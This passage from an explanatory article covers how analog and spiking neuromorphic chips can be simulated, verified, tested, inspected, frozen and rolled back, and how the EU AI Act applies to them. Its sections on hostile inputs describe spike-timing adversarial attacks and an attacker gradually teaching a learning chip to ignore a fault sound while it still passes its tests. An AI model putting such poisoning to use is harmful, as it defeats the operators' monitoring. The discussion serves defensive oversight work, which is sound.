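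This makes settling networks much easier to simulate, including the resistor and transistor networks that learn by comparing two states. Crossbar chips that run conventional layered networks are also fairly manageable, because an error passes through a fixed number of layers and so can't grow indefinitely.

Some networks that settle have several resting states, and a small error near the boundary between two of them can send the twin to the wrong one. A spiking neuron's threshold is the same kind of boundary. A network that settles quickly also loses information about its earlier inputs quickly, so designers can't simply make every network as stable as possible.

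Learning adds a slower process that may itself be stable or unstable. If two inputs compete for a neuron under plain STDP and the twin slightly favors a different input than the chip does, runaway weight growth may leave the two responding to different inputs. Rules with a restraining term, such as Oja's, can shrink small differences between them. The operator can also periodically reload the twin with the chip's actual weights, which is easiest when those weights are digital.

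### Ideal analog networks and real noise

If analog networks could compute things that digital computers can't, no software twin could be complete. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that an idealised neural network can compute such things if its weights are real numbers of unlimited precision.

The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits in one weight. Alan Turing showed that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But the binary digits of a weight could record the answers. The first digit would be 1 if the first program on a list of all programs eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't, the second digit would do the same for the second program, and so on. A network that could read those digits one by one would solve Turing's problem.

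No physical weight could store those digits. Noise of one part in a thousand already hides everything beyond about the tenth binary digit, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. More generally, Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that any amount of analog noise, however small, reduces the networks they studied to the power of finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of distinct states. Their model covers analog networks and networks of spiking neurons.

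A real digital computer also has a limited number of states, so this removes one reason to think analog chips can't be simulated in principle. But it doesn't make them easy to predict. If each of BrainScaleS-2's 512 membrane voltages had only 100 distinguishable levels, the chip would have 10¹⁰²⁴ combinations of voltages. The theorem also doesn't show how a noisy neuron will behave in a particular run, for which a twin can give only probabilities. Chaos is a separate obstacle, since a simulation can use the right equations and still lack accurate enough measurements.

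### Proving that a fixed network is safe

Formal verification uses rigorous mathematics to determine whether a network has some property for every input in a given region, as *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains. The property that researchers usually study is local robustness. A network *f* is robust around an input *x*\* if

top class of *f*(*x*) = top class of *f*(*x*\*) whenever the distance from *x* to *x*\* is at most *ε*.

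A successful proof covers every input in that region, including those no tester would think to try. It doesn't show that the original answer was correct, or that the network is safe outside the region.

For spiking networks, the distance can be the total amount by which someone shifts the input spikes in time. Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, tested networks that receive one spike from each pixel of an image, with brighter pixels firing earlier. They first translated each network into logical constraints and had a general-purpose solver look for a shift that changed the answer. They then replaced the solver with a direct search, which runs the network on every allowed combination of shifts. For images of handwritten digits that turned out to be robust, the average times were:

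| Method | Hidden neurons | Time steps | Total shift allowed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 20 | 5 | 1 step | 4.7 hours |
| Direct search | 20 | 5 | 1 step | 0.17 seconds |
| Direct search | 512 | 256 | 1 step | 5 seconds |
| Direct search | 512 | 256 | 2 steps | 29 minutes |

The direct search scales well with network size but poorly with the size of the timing shift. An image of 784 pixels allows at most 1,568 single-step changes, because each spike can move one step earlier or later. A total shift of two steps allows about 1.2 million combinations, and three steps about 640 million. If checking time grew in proportion to the number of combinations, checking one image for three steps would take more than a week. Each proof also covers only one image, and the group checked 14.

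Other methods calculate the range within which each neuron's voltage must stay, which avoids trying every input. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapted two such methods from conventional networks and used them during training. This reduced errors under attack by up to 37.7%, but lowered accuracy on normal inputs by 3.7%.

Verification becomes much harder when neurons fire probabilistically, as noisy analog neurons do. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) describes a method that lists every state a network can reach and calculates the probability of moving from one to another. In the most detailed model, a single neuron has 18 reachable states and a chain of four has 362,289. A five-neuron network exceeded the two gigabytes of memory available.

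Rounding the weights to a few whole numbers shrinks the problem. With weights from −3 to 3, a simplified model of the four-neuron chain has only 88 states. The researchers estimate that the method could handle chains of about eight neurons in full detail, or more than ten if it leaves out the pause after each spike.

Rounding can change whether a neuron fires. If two active inputs each have a weight of 50 and the threshold is 120, their sum is 100 and the neuron should not fire. After rounding, each weight becomes 2 and the threshold becomes 4, so the sum reaches the threshold and the neuron fires. Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that the original and rounded neurons can disagree only within a "gray zone" around the original threshold. With two inputs and these coarse weights, the zone extends from about 33 units below the threshold to 67 above it.

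A proof about an analog chip needs a similar margin for mismatch and drift. If a neuron's real threshold may be up to 10% above or below its nominal value, the proof has to hold throughout that range. A wide enough range may leave nothing useful to prove. Noise also weakens results that are exact in a model. For example, Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that a neuron below its threshold stays silent forever once its input stops, but electrical noise might still push a physical neuron over the threshold.

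Two further projects verify small circuits that could serve as building blocks. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (2025) uses contracts, which guarantee what a circuit will do if its inputs meet stated conditions. *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq* (2025) uses Rocq, software that checks mathematical proofs. If engineers can combine such results, they may not have to analyse a large network all at once.

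### Proving limits on learning

All of these proofs apply to a network with fixed weights. The owner of a chip that keeps learning needs a proof that covers every set of weights the learning rule could produce, for every sequence of inputs the chip might receive.

Some simple limits on a chip's behavior are provable. Suppose a neuron releases a robot's brake, and three connections lead to it from a camera. The neuron needs a total input of 70 to fire, digital logic caps each camera weight at 20, and each connection can deliver at most one spike before the voltage leaks away. The camera's total input can then never exceed 60, so the camera alone can't release the brake, whatever the chip learns.

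Analog errors reduce the safety margin. If every synapse is 10% too strong, the total could reach 66, which is still safe. If the threshold is also 10% too low, at 63, the proof fails. A chip that rewires itself could also connect more camera inputs to the neuron, so the proof requires limits on the wiring as well as the weights. Memristors don't store a number that digital logic can cap, although their physical maximum might serve as a limit. A nanowire network has no designated camera connections to limit.

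It is much harder to prove that a chip will still recognise a pedestrian after a year of learning. The 18 active synapses in the iris experiment have six-bit weights, so together they have 64¹⁸ possible settings, or about 3 × 10³². Checking a billion settings per second would take around 10¹⁶ years. A mathematical argument about the learning rule could exclude most of them at once, as with Oja's rule, but nobody has such an argument for most rules in large spiking networks. Zandian Jazi and colleagues leave verifying networks with feedback loops, and using verification during learning, to future work.

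### What testing can establish

Testing needs no model of the chip, which makes it attractive for analog hardware. Suppose a chip passes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The statistical rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of a chip that has completed *n* trials without a failure. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of revealing a failure. A chip that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still get ten of them wrong. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

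The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. It also applies to an average, which can hide failures concentrated in a few inputs. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, took 100 recordings of spoken commands and tried every way of moving one input count 5 milliseconds earlier or later. This took 725,070 runs of a simulated spiking network. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 84.00% to 84.54%, because some changes corrected mistakes. But for 13 of the 84 recordings that the network had originally classified correctly, at least one change made the answer wrong, and five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful changes.

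Targeted searches with a limited number of runs missed some of these rare cases. A search guided by the network's gradients had to cover 73% of the possible changes to the correctly classified recordings before it found all 13 vulnerable ones. Testing a random sample could easily give a good estimate of average accuracy and still miss these cases.

The 3,000 trials support a weaker conclusion if chips differ. Suppose 5% of a manufacturer's chips fail on 2% of inputs and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is 0.1%, but a tester who picks one chip has a 95% chance of getting one that never fails, however long the test lasts. Running one trial on each of 3,000 chips would give a valid bound on the average, but the owner of a bad chip would still see 20 times as many failures as that average. If the manufacturer instead tested 30 chips thoroughly and found them all good, as many as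 10% of its chips could still be bad.

Dikmen also compared two separately trained spiking networks with nearly the same accuracy on held-out recordings. Small timing changes altered one network's answers about five times as often as the other's.

Learning also means that the trials are not independent. Each input can change the weights, so the chip at trial 3,000 is slightly different from the chip at trial 1. The tester could switch learning off, but the result would then apply only to the weights at that moment.

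To estimate what learning will do, a tester has to treat a whole learning history as one trial. For example, to bound the chance that a chip will become unsafe within a month at 0.1%, a tester would need 3,000 separate months of learning without a failure, each starting from the same initial state. BrainScaleS-2 can run through a month of biological time in about 43 minutes. One chip could therefore complete all 3,000 histories in 90 days if a simulated environment could keep up and supply realistic experiences, but the result would apply only to that chip.

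### Hostile inputs

The rule of three doesn't protect against an attacker, who can search for the rare inputs that cause failures. In an adversarial attack, the attacker changes an input slightly so that the network gives the wrong answer. For spiking networks, the change may be only in the timing of spikes. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, study attacks that shift spikes in time without adding or removing any, so a check that only counts spikes would not detect them.

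Spiking networks can look more robust than they are. Most attacks use the slope of the network's error to find input changes that cause mistakes. On spiking networks, attacks have to approximate that slope with a surrogate gradient, as training does, and a poor surrogate weakens the attack. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adjusted the surrogate separately for each neuron, moment and input. On one network trained to resist attacks, their method succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a standard attack. On another design, it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 45% for an earlier attack. They conclude that researchers have greatly overestimated the robustness of these networks.

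Analog noise makes ordinary prediction harder, but it can help protect a network against adversarial attacks. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran an image classifier on IBM's phase-change memory chip and tried three kinds of attack. All three succeeded less often on the chip than against the same network in software or on a simulated digital accelerator. The chip's accuracy without an attack was 84.3%, about four percentage points lower than in software.

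An attacker with full access to the chip could measure its signals, estimate the weights it was really using, and design inputs for that particular chip. These attacks worked better than those prepared on a general model of the hardware, but less well than attacks on the digital version. In simulations where different kinds of noise were set to reduce accuracy equally, noise at the outputs protected the network more than noise in the weights. A simulated language model with about 125 million weights also became more robust.

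Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with a different source of randomness. When they converted images into random spikes, the most successful attack worked only 64% of the time, even though it averaged over repeated random draws to reduce their effect. The comparison with the attack that reached 88% isn't exact, because this one took half as many steps. Accuracy also fell from 79% to 72%. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, from a separate project, combines random firing with training that keeps voltages away from the threshold, where small disturbances matter most.

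Noise probably provides some protection, but an owner shouldn't rely on it as the main defence. Lammie and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as engineers make the devices more precise. Wang's results also show that apparent robustness can quickly disappear under a better attack. Noise also makes testing slower, because the same hostile input may fail once and succeed the next time.

Lammie and colleagues point out that inputs designed to attack one analog chip are specific to it, which makes it harder to attack many chips at once. This also limits defensive testing, because a weakness found on one chip may not appear on another. A chip that learns in use faces another threat because its ordinary inputs are also its training data. An attacker who controls what its sensors receive might gradually teach it something harmful without changing its software.

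### Are digital models any easier to predict?

A large advantage of digital networks is that an exact copy can behave exactly as the original does. Even if the network is chaotic, two copies that start with the same bits and perform the same operations on the same inputs will stay identical. This also works for a digital chip that learns, provided the operator records every input and any random numbers it uses. Engineers can divide millions of tests among many copies and combine the results.

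In practice, digital runs can also differ. When Dikmen reversed the order in which a graphics processor handled recordings in each batch, 531 of 9,981 answers changed because part of the software let recordings in the same batch influence one another. Once Dikmen separated them, the order no longer affected the results. Switching between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor changed 26 of 25,820 answers on particularly sensitive inputs. Unlike analog noise, these differences had causes that an engineer could trace and mostly remove.

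Even an exact copy of a network doesn't show what it will do on an input nobody has tried. Seong and colleagues consider spiking networks generally harder to verify than conventional ones, because their behaviour unfolds over time and their neurons switch abruptly. But much of the verification work on conventional networks also concentrates on narrow properties such as local robustness, which are of little use for predicting how a large model will behave over a long task. A small analog classifier with fixed weights and a limited set of inputs may therefore be easier to predict than a large digital model that writes and runs its own programs. When networks of the same size do the same task, the digital one is easier to predict, and the difference is largest when the chips keep learning.

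## Inspecting, freezing and resetting a chip that keeps learning

An owner who can't predict what a chip will learn can still watch it, stop its learning and undo changes that went wrong. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that neuromorphic systems are "harder to freeze, replicate, or inspect" than conventional AI. Whether that is true depends mostly on where a chip stores its weights.

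### Reading a chip with digital weights

Pehle and colleagues describe how BrainScaleS-2 stores each synapse's six-bit weight and six-bit address in digital memory. An operator who reads every synapse and knows which sources the routing logic sends to each row can list all of the learned wiring. Billaudelle and colleagues reconstructed their iris network this way from its addresses.

The list is small, at about 197 kilobytes for 131,072 synapses of 12 bits each. The earlier prototype in *Demonstrating Hybrid Learning in a Flexible Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2016) had four more bits per synapse for adjusting its spike-timing sensor. At 16 bits per synapse, the list would still be just 262 kilobytes.

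Because of mismatch, the same stored weight can still have slightly different effects in different circuits, and measuring those effects takes time. On the older BrainScaleS wafer, the analog readout couldn't measure all the neuron circuits in parallel, so the operators calibrated the weights once per wafer instead of once per neuron. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* reports that the remaining differences between neurons were the main source of error in that calibration.

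BrainScaleS-2 has a better readout, but an operator must still choose between coverage and detail. One set of converters samples a whole row of the chip at once and can follow all the membrane voltages, though fairly coarsely. According to Müller and colleagues, a separate, faster converter records single neurons with much finer timing. To get detailed traces from all 512 neurons, the operator would have to run the same experiment hundreds of times, but the analog circuits never repeat a run exactly.

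Spikes are easier to record because they are already digital messages, but the link to the outside computer limits how many can be recorded. Müller's group recorded 12 neurons each firing a million times per second, which was roughly the most the system could handle without losing data. Divided among 512 neurons, that is about 23,000 spikes per second each. The neuron in the earlier worked example fires about 72,000 times per second, so a chip full of such neurons would produce about three times as many spikes as the link can carry. The link could easily carry the spikes from a network in which most neurons are silent.

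### Reading analog memory and nanowires

An operator can also read every device in a memristor crossbar, one row at a time. In the earlier grid of two rows and two columns, applying 0.1 volts to row 1 and holding row 2 at zero would produce currents of 1 and 3 microamperes in the columns. Dividing these by the voltage gives 10 and 30 microsiemens, the conductances of the two devices in row 1. An array with 256 rows and 256 columns takes 256 such steps to read all 65,536 conductances.

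These readings are complete but not exact. Averaging a hundred of them cuts random noise about tenfold, but it doesn't remove a converter's fixed errors, and the devices may drift afterwards. A digital copy of the weights, like the one in Wu's training system, helps a good deal because it records exactly what the memristors are supposed to hold, although the values they actually hold may differ.

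Nanowire networks are much harder to read, because experimenters can access them only through the electrodes. With two electrodes, an experimenter can measure only the conductance of the whole network. *Ergodicity, lack thereof, and the performance of reservoir computing with memristive networks* (2023) uses this conductance to characterise its realistic nanowire model.

More electrodes help less than one might hope. For signals too weak to change the junctions, the network behaves like a web of resistors. Measurements between *m* electrodes can then provide at most

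*m* (*m* − 1) / 2

independent numbers. For the 16 electrodes on Zhu's device, that is 120. The network that Rajesh and colleagues simulated had 9,905 junctions, and 120 measurements can't determine 9,905 unknown conductances. A great many different internal states would look identical from outside.

Caravelli and colleagues cite attempts to see further inside a material, including voltage maps and tomography, which infers the conductance inside from measurements at the edges. Such maps can show which regions carry the current, but they don't provide a list of connections like the one from BrainScaleS-2.

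### Why a readable state is not yet an understood one

The owner of an ordinary neural network can read every weight and still be unable to explain what the network does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the network's internal computations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes its work as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks.

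A clear explanation of a network's activity may still be wrong. A popular method breaks the activity into "features" that are easier to interpret than single neurons, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the same activity can be broken down in more than one way. Suppose two neurons have activities of 3 and 2. That could be three units of a feature carried by the first neuron and two of a feature carried by the second, or two units of a feature they share plus one unit of the first neuron's own. The activity alone doesn't show which description matches how the network computes.

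Spiking networks are more complicated because the timing of spikes matters and the neurons' response has no usable slope. Researchers have made some progress on them in 2026, all of it in networks simulated on ordinary computers.

In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained small spiking networks to tell three handwritten digits apart, using only 0 and 1 as weights, and translated the firing of every neuron into logical statements. To explain an output, a solver went through the pixels of an image one at a time and dropped each one that wasn't needed to guarantee that output. The remaining pixels guarantee the network's output at that moment whatever values the others take, and removing any one of them would lose that guarantee.

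Finding such an explanation took three to eight minutes on average with the faster of two solvers, and six to eleven hours with the other. The explanations contained between 98 and 214 of an image's 784 pixels. For networks that recognised all ten digits, they grew to as many as 437 pixels. An explanation that covers more than half the image is still sound, but a person can't learn much from it.

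The same experiments are a good argument for reading the wiring. Kar and colleagues also tried SHAP, a widely used method for estimating each input's importance without looking inside the network. On average, 47% of the inputs that SHAP rated as relevant had no working connection to the network's hidden layer, so they couldn't have influenced the result. Taking a hundred times more samples reduced the share from 57% to 37%. On a chip like BrainScaleS-2, an inspector could spot these mistakes immediately from the wiring list.

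Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot (2026) studied larger networks, spiking versions of the transformer, in *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems*. Integrated gradients, a standard method, scores each pixel of an image by fading the image in from black and adding up the slope of the output with respect to that pixel along the way. The scores should sum to the total change in the output. On spiking networks, which need surrogate gradients, the sum was typically off by about a quarter.

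Their alternative, which needs no slopes, makes the neurons and attention links for each patch of the image fire at random at their usual average rate, then returns them to normal one patch at a time. Each change in the output counts towards the patch just restored, so the scores always add up to the total change. To check the scores, the group deleted or inserted the highest-scoring patches first and measured how quickly the network's confidence changed. Over six versions of this test, the new method never ranked below fourth out of ten. The best competitor had a slightly better average rank but dropped to about seventh on some versions.

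The networks were compact and only 64% accurate on small colour photographs. With the published settings, explaining one image takes about 13,000 runs of the network. An analog chip might be fast enough for that, but its noise would affect every score, and it would need a way to randomise individual units. A map of important patches shows an overseer what a decision depended on, but not how the network reached it.

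*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) instead examines activity inside a trained spiking network with 11.2 million weights. For each neuron, it identifies the neurons in the previous layer whose spikes coincide with that neuron's more often than expected by chance. The number of these partners firing together predicted whether the neuron would fire, and knowing which partners they were added little. Most neurons stayed nearly silent until between 5% and 16% of their partners fired at once, which happened in only about 8% of cases. Reliable information about the input image's category appeared only in those bursts.

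This approach suits hybrid chips because it needs only spikes, which the chips already send as digital messages. It also suggests that an overseer who monitors only average activity or occasional samples could miss important moments. But the groups are based on correlation, and many of the partners have no direct connection to the neuron they predict. Nobody has yet silenced a group to see whether the network's decision changes.

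Each of these explanations describes a network at one moment. If a chip changes its weights every second, an explanation that takes eight minutes to find will be out of date before it is finished. Inspecting a learning chip properly therefore usually requires stopping its learning first.

### Freezing a chip

Billaudelle and colleagues disabled updates to their chip's weights and wiring whenever they tested it on flowers it hadn't trained on, because otherwise the test itself could have changed the network. Freezing the chip is simple on BrainScaleS-2 because a program on the embedded processors makes all the lasting changes, and if it stops, the digital memory keeps its contents exactly.

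The chip's behaviour can still vary. Membrane voltages and adaptation currents keep responding to inputs, as they should. Grübl and colleagues also describe short-term plasticity in the circuits that drive the synapse rows, which briefly changes connection strengths without altering the stored weights. These effects fade, but drift in the analog circuits can last much longer.

In the earlier worked example, if the neuron's threshold drifted up by 2%, its first spike would come about 4% later, or 13% later with the weaker drive of 16 millivolts. A chip that kept learning might adjust its weights to compensate, at least partly, but a frozen chip can't, so its owner has to recalibrate it from time to time. Müller and colleagues can do this on the chip itself in about half a minute for simple integrate-and-fire neurons.

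To freeze a memristor array, the operator stops sending write pulses. The conductances that store its weights then stay roughly constant, though they can drift. The transistor network that Dillavou and colleagues built holds its weights less well. It stores them as charge on leaky capacitors, so it slowly loses what it has learned once learning is switched off.

An operator can't switch off a nanowire network's plasticity because, as *Emergence of Winner-takes-all Connectivity Paths in Random Nanowire Networks* (2018) explains, the junctions change in response to the input signals. Voltages differ from junction to junction, so a signal that holds one steady may strengthen another and let the filament in a third dissolve. Removing the signal doesn't freeze the network either, because most filaments then fade. The operator can freeze the digital output layer, which is enough for some uses,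 but the material behind it will keep changing.

### Limiting and approving updates

An owner who wants a chip to adapt can restrict its learning instead of stopping it. The simplest restriction is a limit on the size of each update. If each weight on BrainScaleS-2 could change by at most one step per hour, a sudden burst of strange inputs could do little damage in an afternoon. A weight could still go from 0 to 63 in 63 hours, so the limit gives the owner time to notice a problem but does not prevent it.

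A limit on how far each weight may move from its approved value is stronger, because it doesn't loosen with time. If the limit is five steps, no weight can be more than five steps from its approved value, even after a year. But small changes can still add up. A neuron with 256 synapses could gain 1,280 steps of input, as much as 20 new full-strength connections would add. The owner would therefore also want to limit the total change for each neuron and the number of connections the chip may rewire.

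Such checks would fit naturally into the program on BrainScaleS-2's embedded processors, which, according to Spilger and colleagues, already determines whether to make an update and how large it should be. A few more lines of code could compare each proposed weight with its limits, log it, and write it to the synapse only if it passes. The cap on spike-timing readings in the iris experiment was a similar but simpler check.

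Each processor serves 65,536 synapses but has only 16 kilobytes of its own memory, far too little for a copy of the approved weights. The copy would have to go into the 256 megabytes of slower memory attached to the FPGA. At one byte per weight, that memory could also hold about 2,000 complete records of the chip's weights. Saving one record per second would fill it in 34 minutes, or more than three weeks of biological time at the chip's speed.

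In this arrangement, the check and the learning rule run on the same processor, which can rewrite almost anything on the chip, so an error in the learning code could bypass the limits. A safer design would put the check in a separate digital circuit between the processor and the synapse memory, where the learning program couldn't alter it.

Numerical limits also don't ensure that the chip will behave well. To test its behavior, the approving processor could hold a batch of proposed changes until the chip is idle, apply them, run a fixed set of test inputs, and keep the changes only if the chip passes.

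With analog memory, the digital logic can approve a pulse but can't be sure how much it will change the device. In the measurements by Dupuis and colleagues, identical pulses changed the devices by widely varying amounts, so the processor would have to read each device after the pulse to check the result. Dillavou's network offers even less control, because its analog circuits make the changes directly and no processor monitors them. An operator can only switch learning on or off, or change how long it lasts.

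### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot is a saved copy of a chip's state. A regression test runs a fixed set of inputs with known answers to check that the chip can still do what it could do before. If the chip fails, the owner can roll it back by reloading an earlier snapshot that passed.

On BrainScaleS-2, a good snapshot includes the neuron settings and the learning program's data as well as the synapses. Each neuron has 80 bits of digital configuration and 24 settings of 10 bits each, which adds about 20 kilobytes for the chip. The learning program may also keep values such as a running average of past rewards, so the snapshot should include the 33 kilobytes of processor memory and anything the program has stored elsewhere. The whole snapshot comes to about 250 kilobytes, so a year of daily snapshots would take up roughly 91 megabytes.

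The snapshot still leaves out whatever the chip holds as charge. Grübl and colleagues explain that the spike-timing measurements are stored on capacitors until a converter reads them, and the membrane voltages are analog too. Losing these values usually matters little, because the timing measurements mainly reflect activity since the last update and the voltages fade within about a millisecond. But a restored chip won't repeat its earlier run spike for spike.

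Drift makes the neuron settings harder to restore than the weights. Settings that gave a time constant of 10 microseconds last year may give 11 today. It is better to reload the old weights and wiring but recalibrate the neurons to their original targets. Müller's software saves each calibration with a record of whether each circuit reached its target, so the operator can see which neurons no longer do.

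An operator can restore a memristor array from a stored list of conductances by writing and checking each device, as HERMES does when it loads its weights. The restored state is close to the old one but not identical, and every rewrite causes some wear on the devices.

No known method can return a nanowire network to a chosen earlier state. Leaving it without a signal partly resets it by clearing much of its short-lived memory, but some changes may be permanent. *Unconventional resistive switching in dense Ag-based nanowire networks with brain-inspired perspectives* (2025) notes that irreversible changes may occur in silver networks, depending on the electrode spacing, the wire density and the electrical signals applied.

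### A pump monitor that forgets

Suppose a factory installs a hybrid chip with digital weights to monitor the sound of a pump. An alarm neuron should fire when a mount is loose or a bearing is worn. The chip uses the learning rule from the iris experiment and updates its weights once a week. Loose mounts are common, but no bearing wears out for months.

The alarm neuron keeps firing for the loose mounts, so the decay term in the rule keeps weakening all its connections. Those that detect loose mounts recover, because their inputs arrive just before the neuron fires. The bearing connections get no such help. If the decay is 10% per week, a bearing weight that starts at 40 will after *n* weeks have fallen to

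*w* = 40 × 0.9ⁿ.

After ten weeks the connection's weight is about 14. If the chip replaces any connection with a weight below 15, it now gives the synapse a new address and can no longer detect a worn bearing. The loss doesn't show in its daily work, because it still catches every loose mount.

A weekly regression test would reveal it. The factory keeps 50 recordings of worn bearings and plays them to the chip with learning switched off. At installation, the chip detects 48 of them. Because the circuits are noisy, the score will vary a little even if nothing has changed. If each recording has a 96% chance of detection, a score of 43 or lower will occur by chance about once in 277 tests, or once in a little over five years of weekly testing, so 43 is a reasonable alarm threshold. A test that mixed the bearings with hundreds of easier recordings might hide the drop in a good overall average.

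When the score falls to 20, the engineers need to know whether learning or drift caused the drop. They reload the snapshot from installation and run the test again. If the score recovers, the learned changes caused the failure. If it stays low, the analog circuits have probably changed, and the engineers should recalibrate the chip or look for a broken part. In this case the score recovers, and the engineers compare the two wiring lists to find which bearing connections have disappeared.

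The rollback restores the chip's ability to recognize bearing sounds but also discards ten weeks of useful adaptation to the loose mounts. If the engineers change nothing else, the chip will lose that ability again in ten weeks. To prevent this, they could exclude the bearing connections from learning, or play some of the stored bearing recordings during each week's update so that those connections stay strong.

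Misleading inputs can produce the same failure. For example, a damaged cable might add clicks that resemble a failing bearing while the pump is healthy, and the chip might learn to ignore them. Every snapshot since the cable failed is then suspect. The engineers can find the last good one by testing the snapshot halfway through that period, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. For a year of weekly snapshots, this takes about six tests, as long as the chip didn't recover after it went bad. They must repair the cable before they let the chip learn again.

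Deliberate corruption is harder to detect. An attacker might teach the chip to ignore one unusual sound that is not among the test recordings, and the chip would still pass every regression test. A log of weight changes might show that something odd had happened, but it would be less useful for working out what the chip had learned.

Rollback also can't repair some failures. After the receptors moved in the iris experiment, reloading the old wiring would have restored useless connections, and freezing the chip would have kept its accuracy at chance. The chip recovered only because it kept learning. Before rolling back, an owner has to find out whether the chip has gotten worse or its surroundings have changed.

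### Testing the claim of Kashif and colleagues

Kashif and colleagues conclude that neuromorphic chips are hard to test from outside, to inspect internally and to check through their development records. They reason that the chips spread their state over millions of weights that keep changing, that tiny differences between weights can alter a whole network's behaviour, and that the updates happen in analog or low-level digital circuits, where they are "inherently difficult to record, freeze, or reproduce".

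This claim is too broad to apply to neuromorphic hardware in general. The paper cites the original description of Intel's Loihi for the difficulty of recording and freezing updates, but Loihi is a fully digital chip whose weights are bits in memory. It also cites IBM's work on running language models on NorthPole for the claim that neuromorphic systems learn continuously, though NorthPole doesn't learn at all. BrainScaleS-2 is a better test because its neurons are analog and it learns in use. Its operators have still listed its wiring, frozen it, logged its updates and copied its learned weights to other circuits with little loss.

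The claim holds much better for self-assembled materials, where nobody can list the connections, stop them changing or make a second network like the first. Analog memory falls in between, and a chip with a digital copy of its weights is much easier to oversee than one without. No analog chip can repeat an exact sequence of voltages and spikes. The claim may also be true of a digital chip in practice if its manufacturer chooses not to provide a way to read the weights or switch off the learning.

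The paper is also right that access alone doesn't produce understanding, but it now looks a little too pessimistic about explaining spiking networks. It argues that people couldn't understand a map of what a spiking network attended to. Sotero's group has since made such maps for small networks, and people can read them, though the maps may have other limits.

Kashif and colleagues propose a simple way to monitor learning, which is to publish the share of weights that change in a given period:

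weight-change ratio = number of weights changed / total number of weights

This assumes that the chip can report its updates, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that updates are inherently hard to record. The ratio is easy to calculate on a digital chip and could reveal that a supposedly frozen chip is learning. But it is a weak measure of risk because it ignores which weights changed and by how much. The iris network used only 18 connections. If it ran on a full-size BrainScaleS-2, rewriting all 18 would change 0.014% of the chip's synapses and could replace everything the network had learned. By contrast, the random term in its learning rule could slightly change most of the active weights at every update without doing harm. A regression test would distinguish the two cases.

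For the three kinds of hardware, the answers come out as follows:

| Hardware | What can an operator read? | What can an operator stop? | What can an operator restore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon with digital weights, such as BrainScaleS-2 | All weights and wiring, exactly; fast voltage traces for only a few neurons at a time | All changes to weights and wiring, but not drift in the analog circuits | Exact weights and wiring; similar behaviour after recalibration |
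| Arrays of analog memory devices | Every conductance, with some measurement error | Write pulses, but not drift in the stored weights | Approximate weights, by rewriting each device from a stored list |
| Self-assembled materials, such as nanowire networks | Signals at the electrodes and rough maps of the interior | Learning in the digital output layer, but not changes in the material | The output layer's weights; rest clears some recent changes in the material but can't bring back an earlier state |

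## How AI law and compute limits apply

Kashif and colleagues argue that AI rules make three assumptions: more computation means more capability and risk, a model's weights stay fixed so that auditors can examine them, and developers can declare their training data. In their view, a neuromorphic chip violates all three because it computes with spikes, rewrites its own weights and learns from whatever its sensors pick up.

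Their survey lists the 2023 US executive order on AI and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as binding laws, but neither is in force. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Canadian bill had died two weeks earlier, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. The main binding law left in their survey is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates most AI according to its use.

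The EU AI Act covers neuromorphic chips. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The definition doesn't specify any hardware and expressly allows for learning in use.

### The training threshold

The Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) pose a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a calculation on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. As a rule of thumb, training takes six of them per weight for every token of text, so a model with 500 billion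 weights that trains on 4 trillion tokens needs

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the threshold.

Kashif and colleagues are right that this count fits neuromorphic hardware badly. BrainScaleS-2 applies six-bit whole-number weights through analog currents, and Loihi 2 uses eight-bit weights. Read literally, the definition in Article 3 would give much of these chips' work a count of zero. But the same is true of a conventional processor that calculates with whole numbers. The revoked US order counted "integer or floating-point operations", which would include Loihi 2's calculations but still not those done with analog currents.

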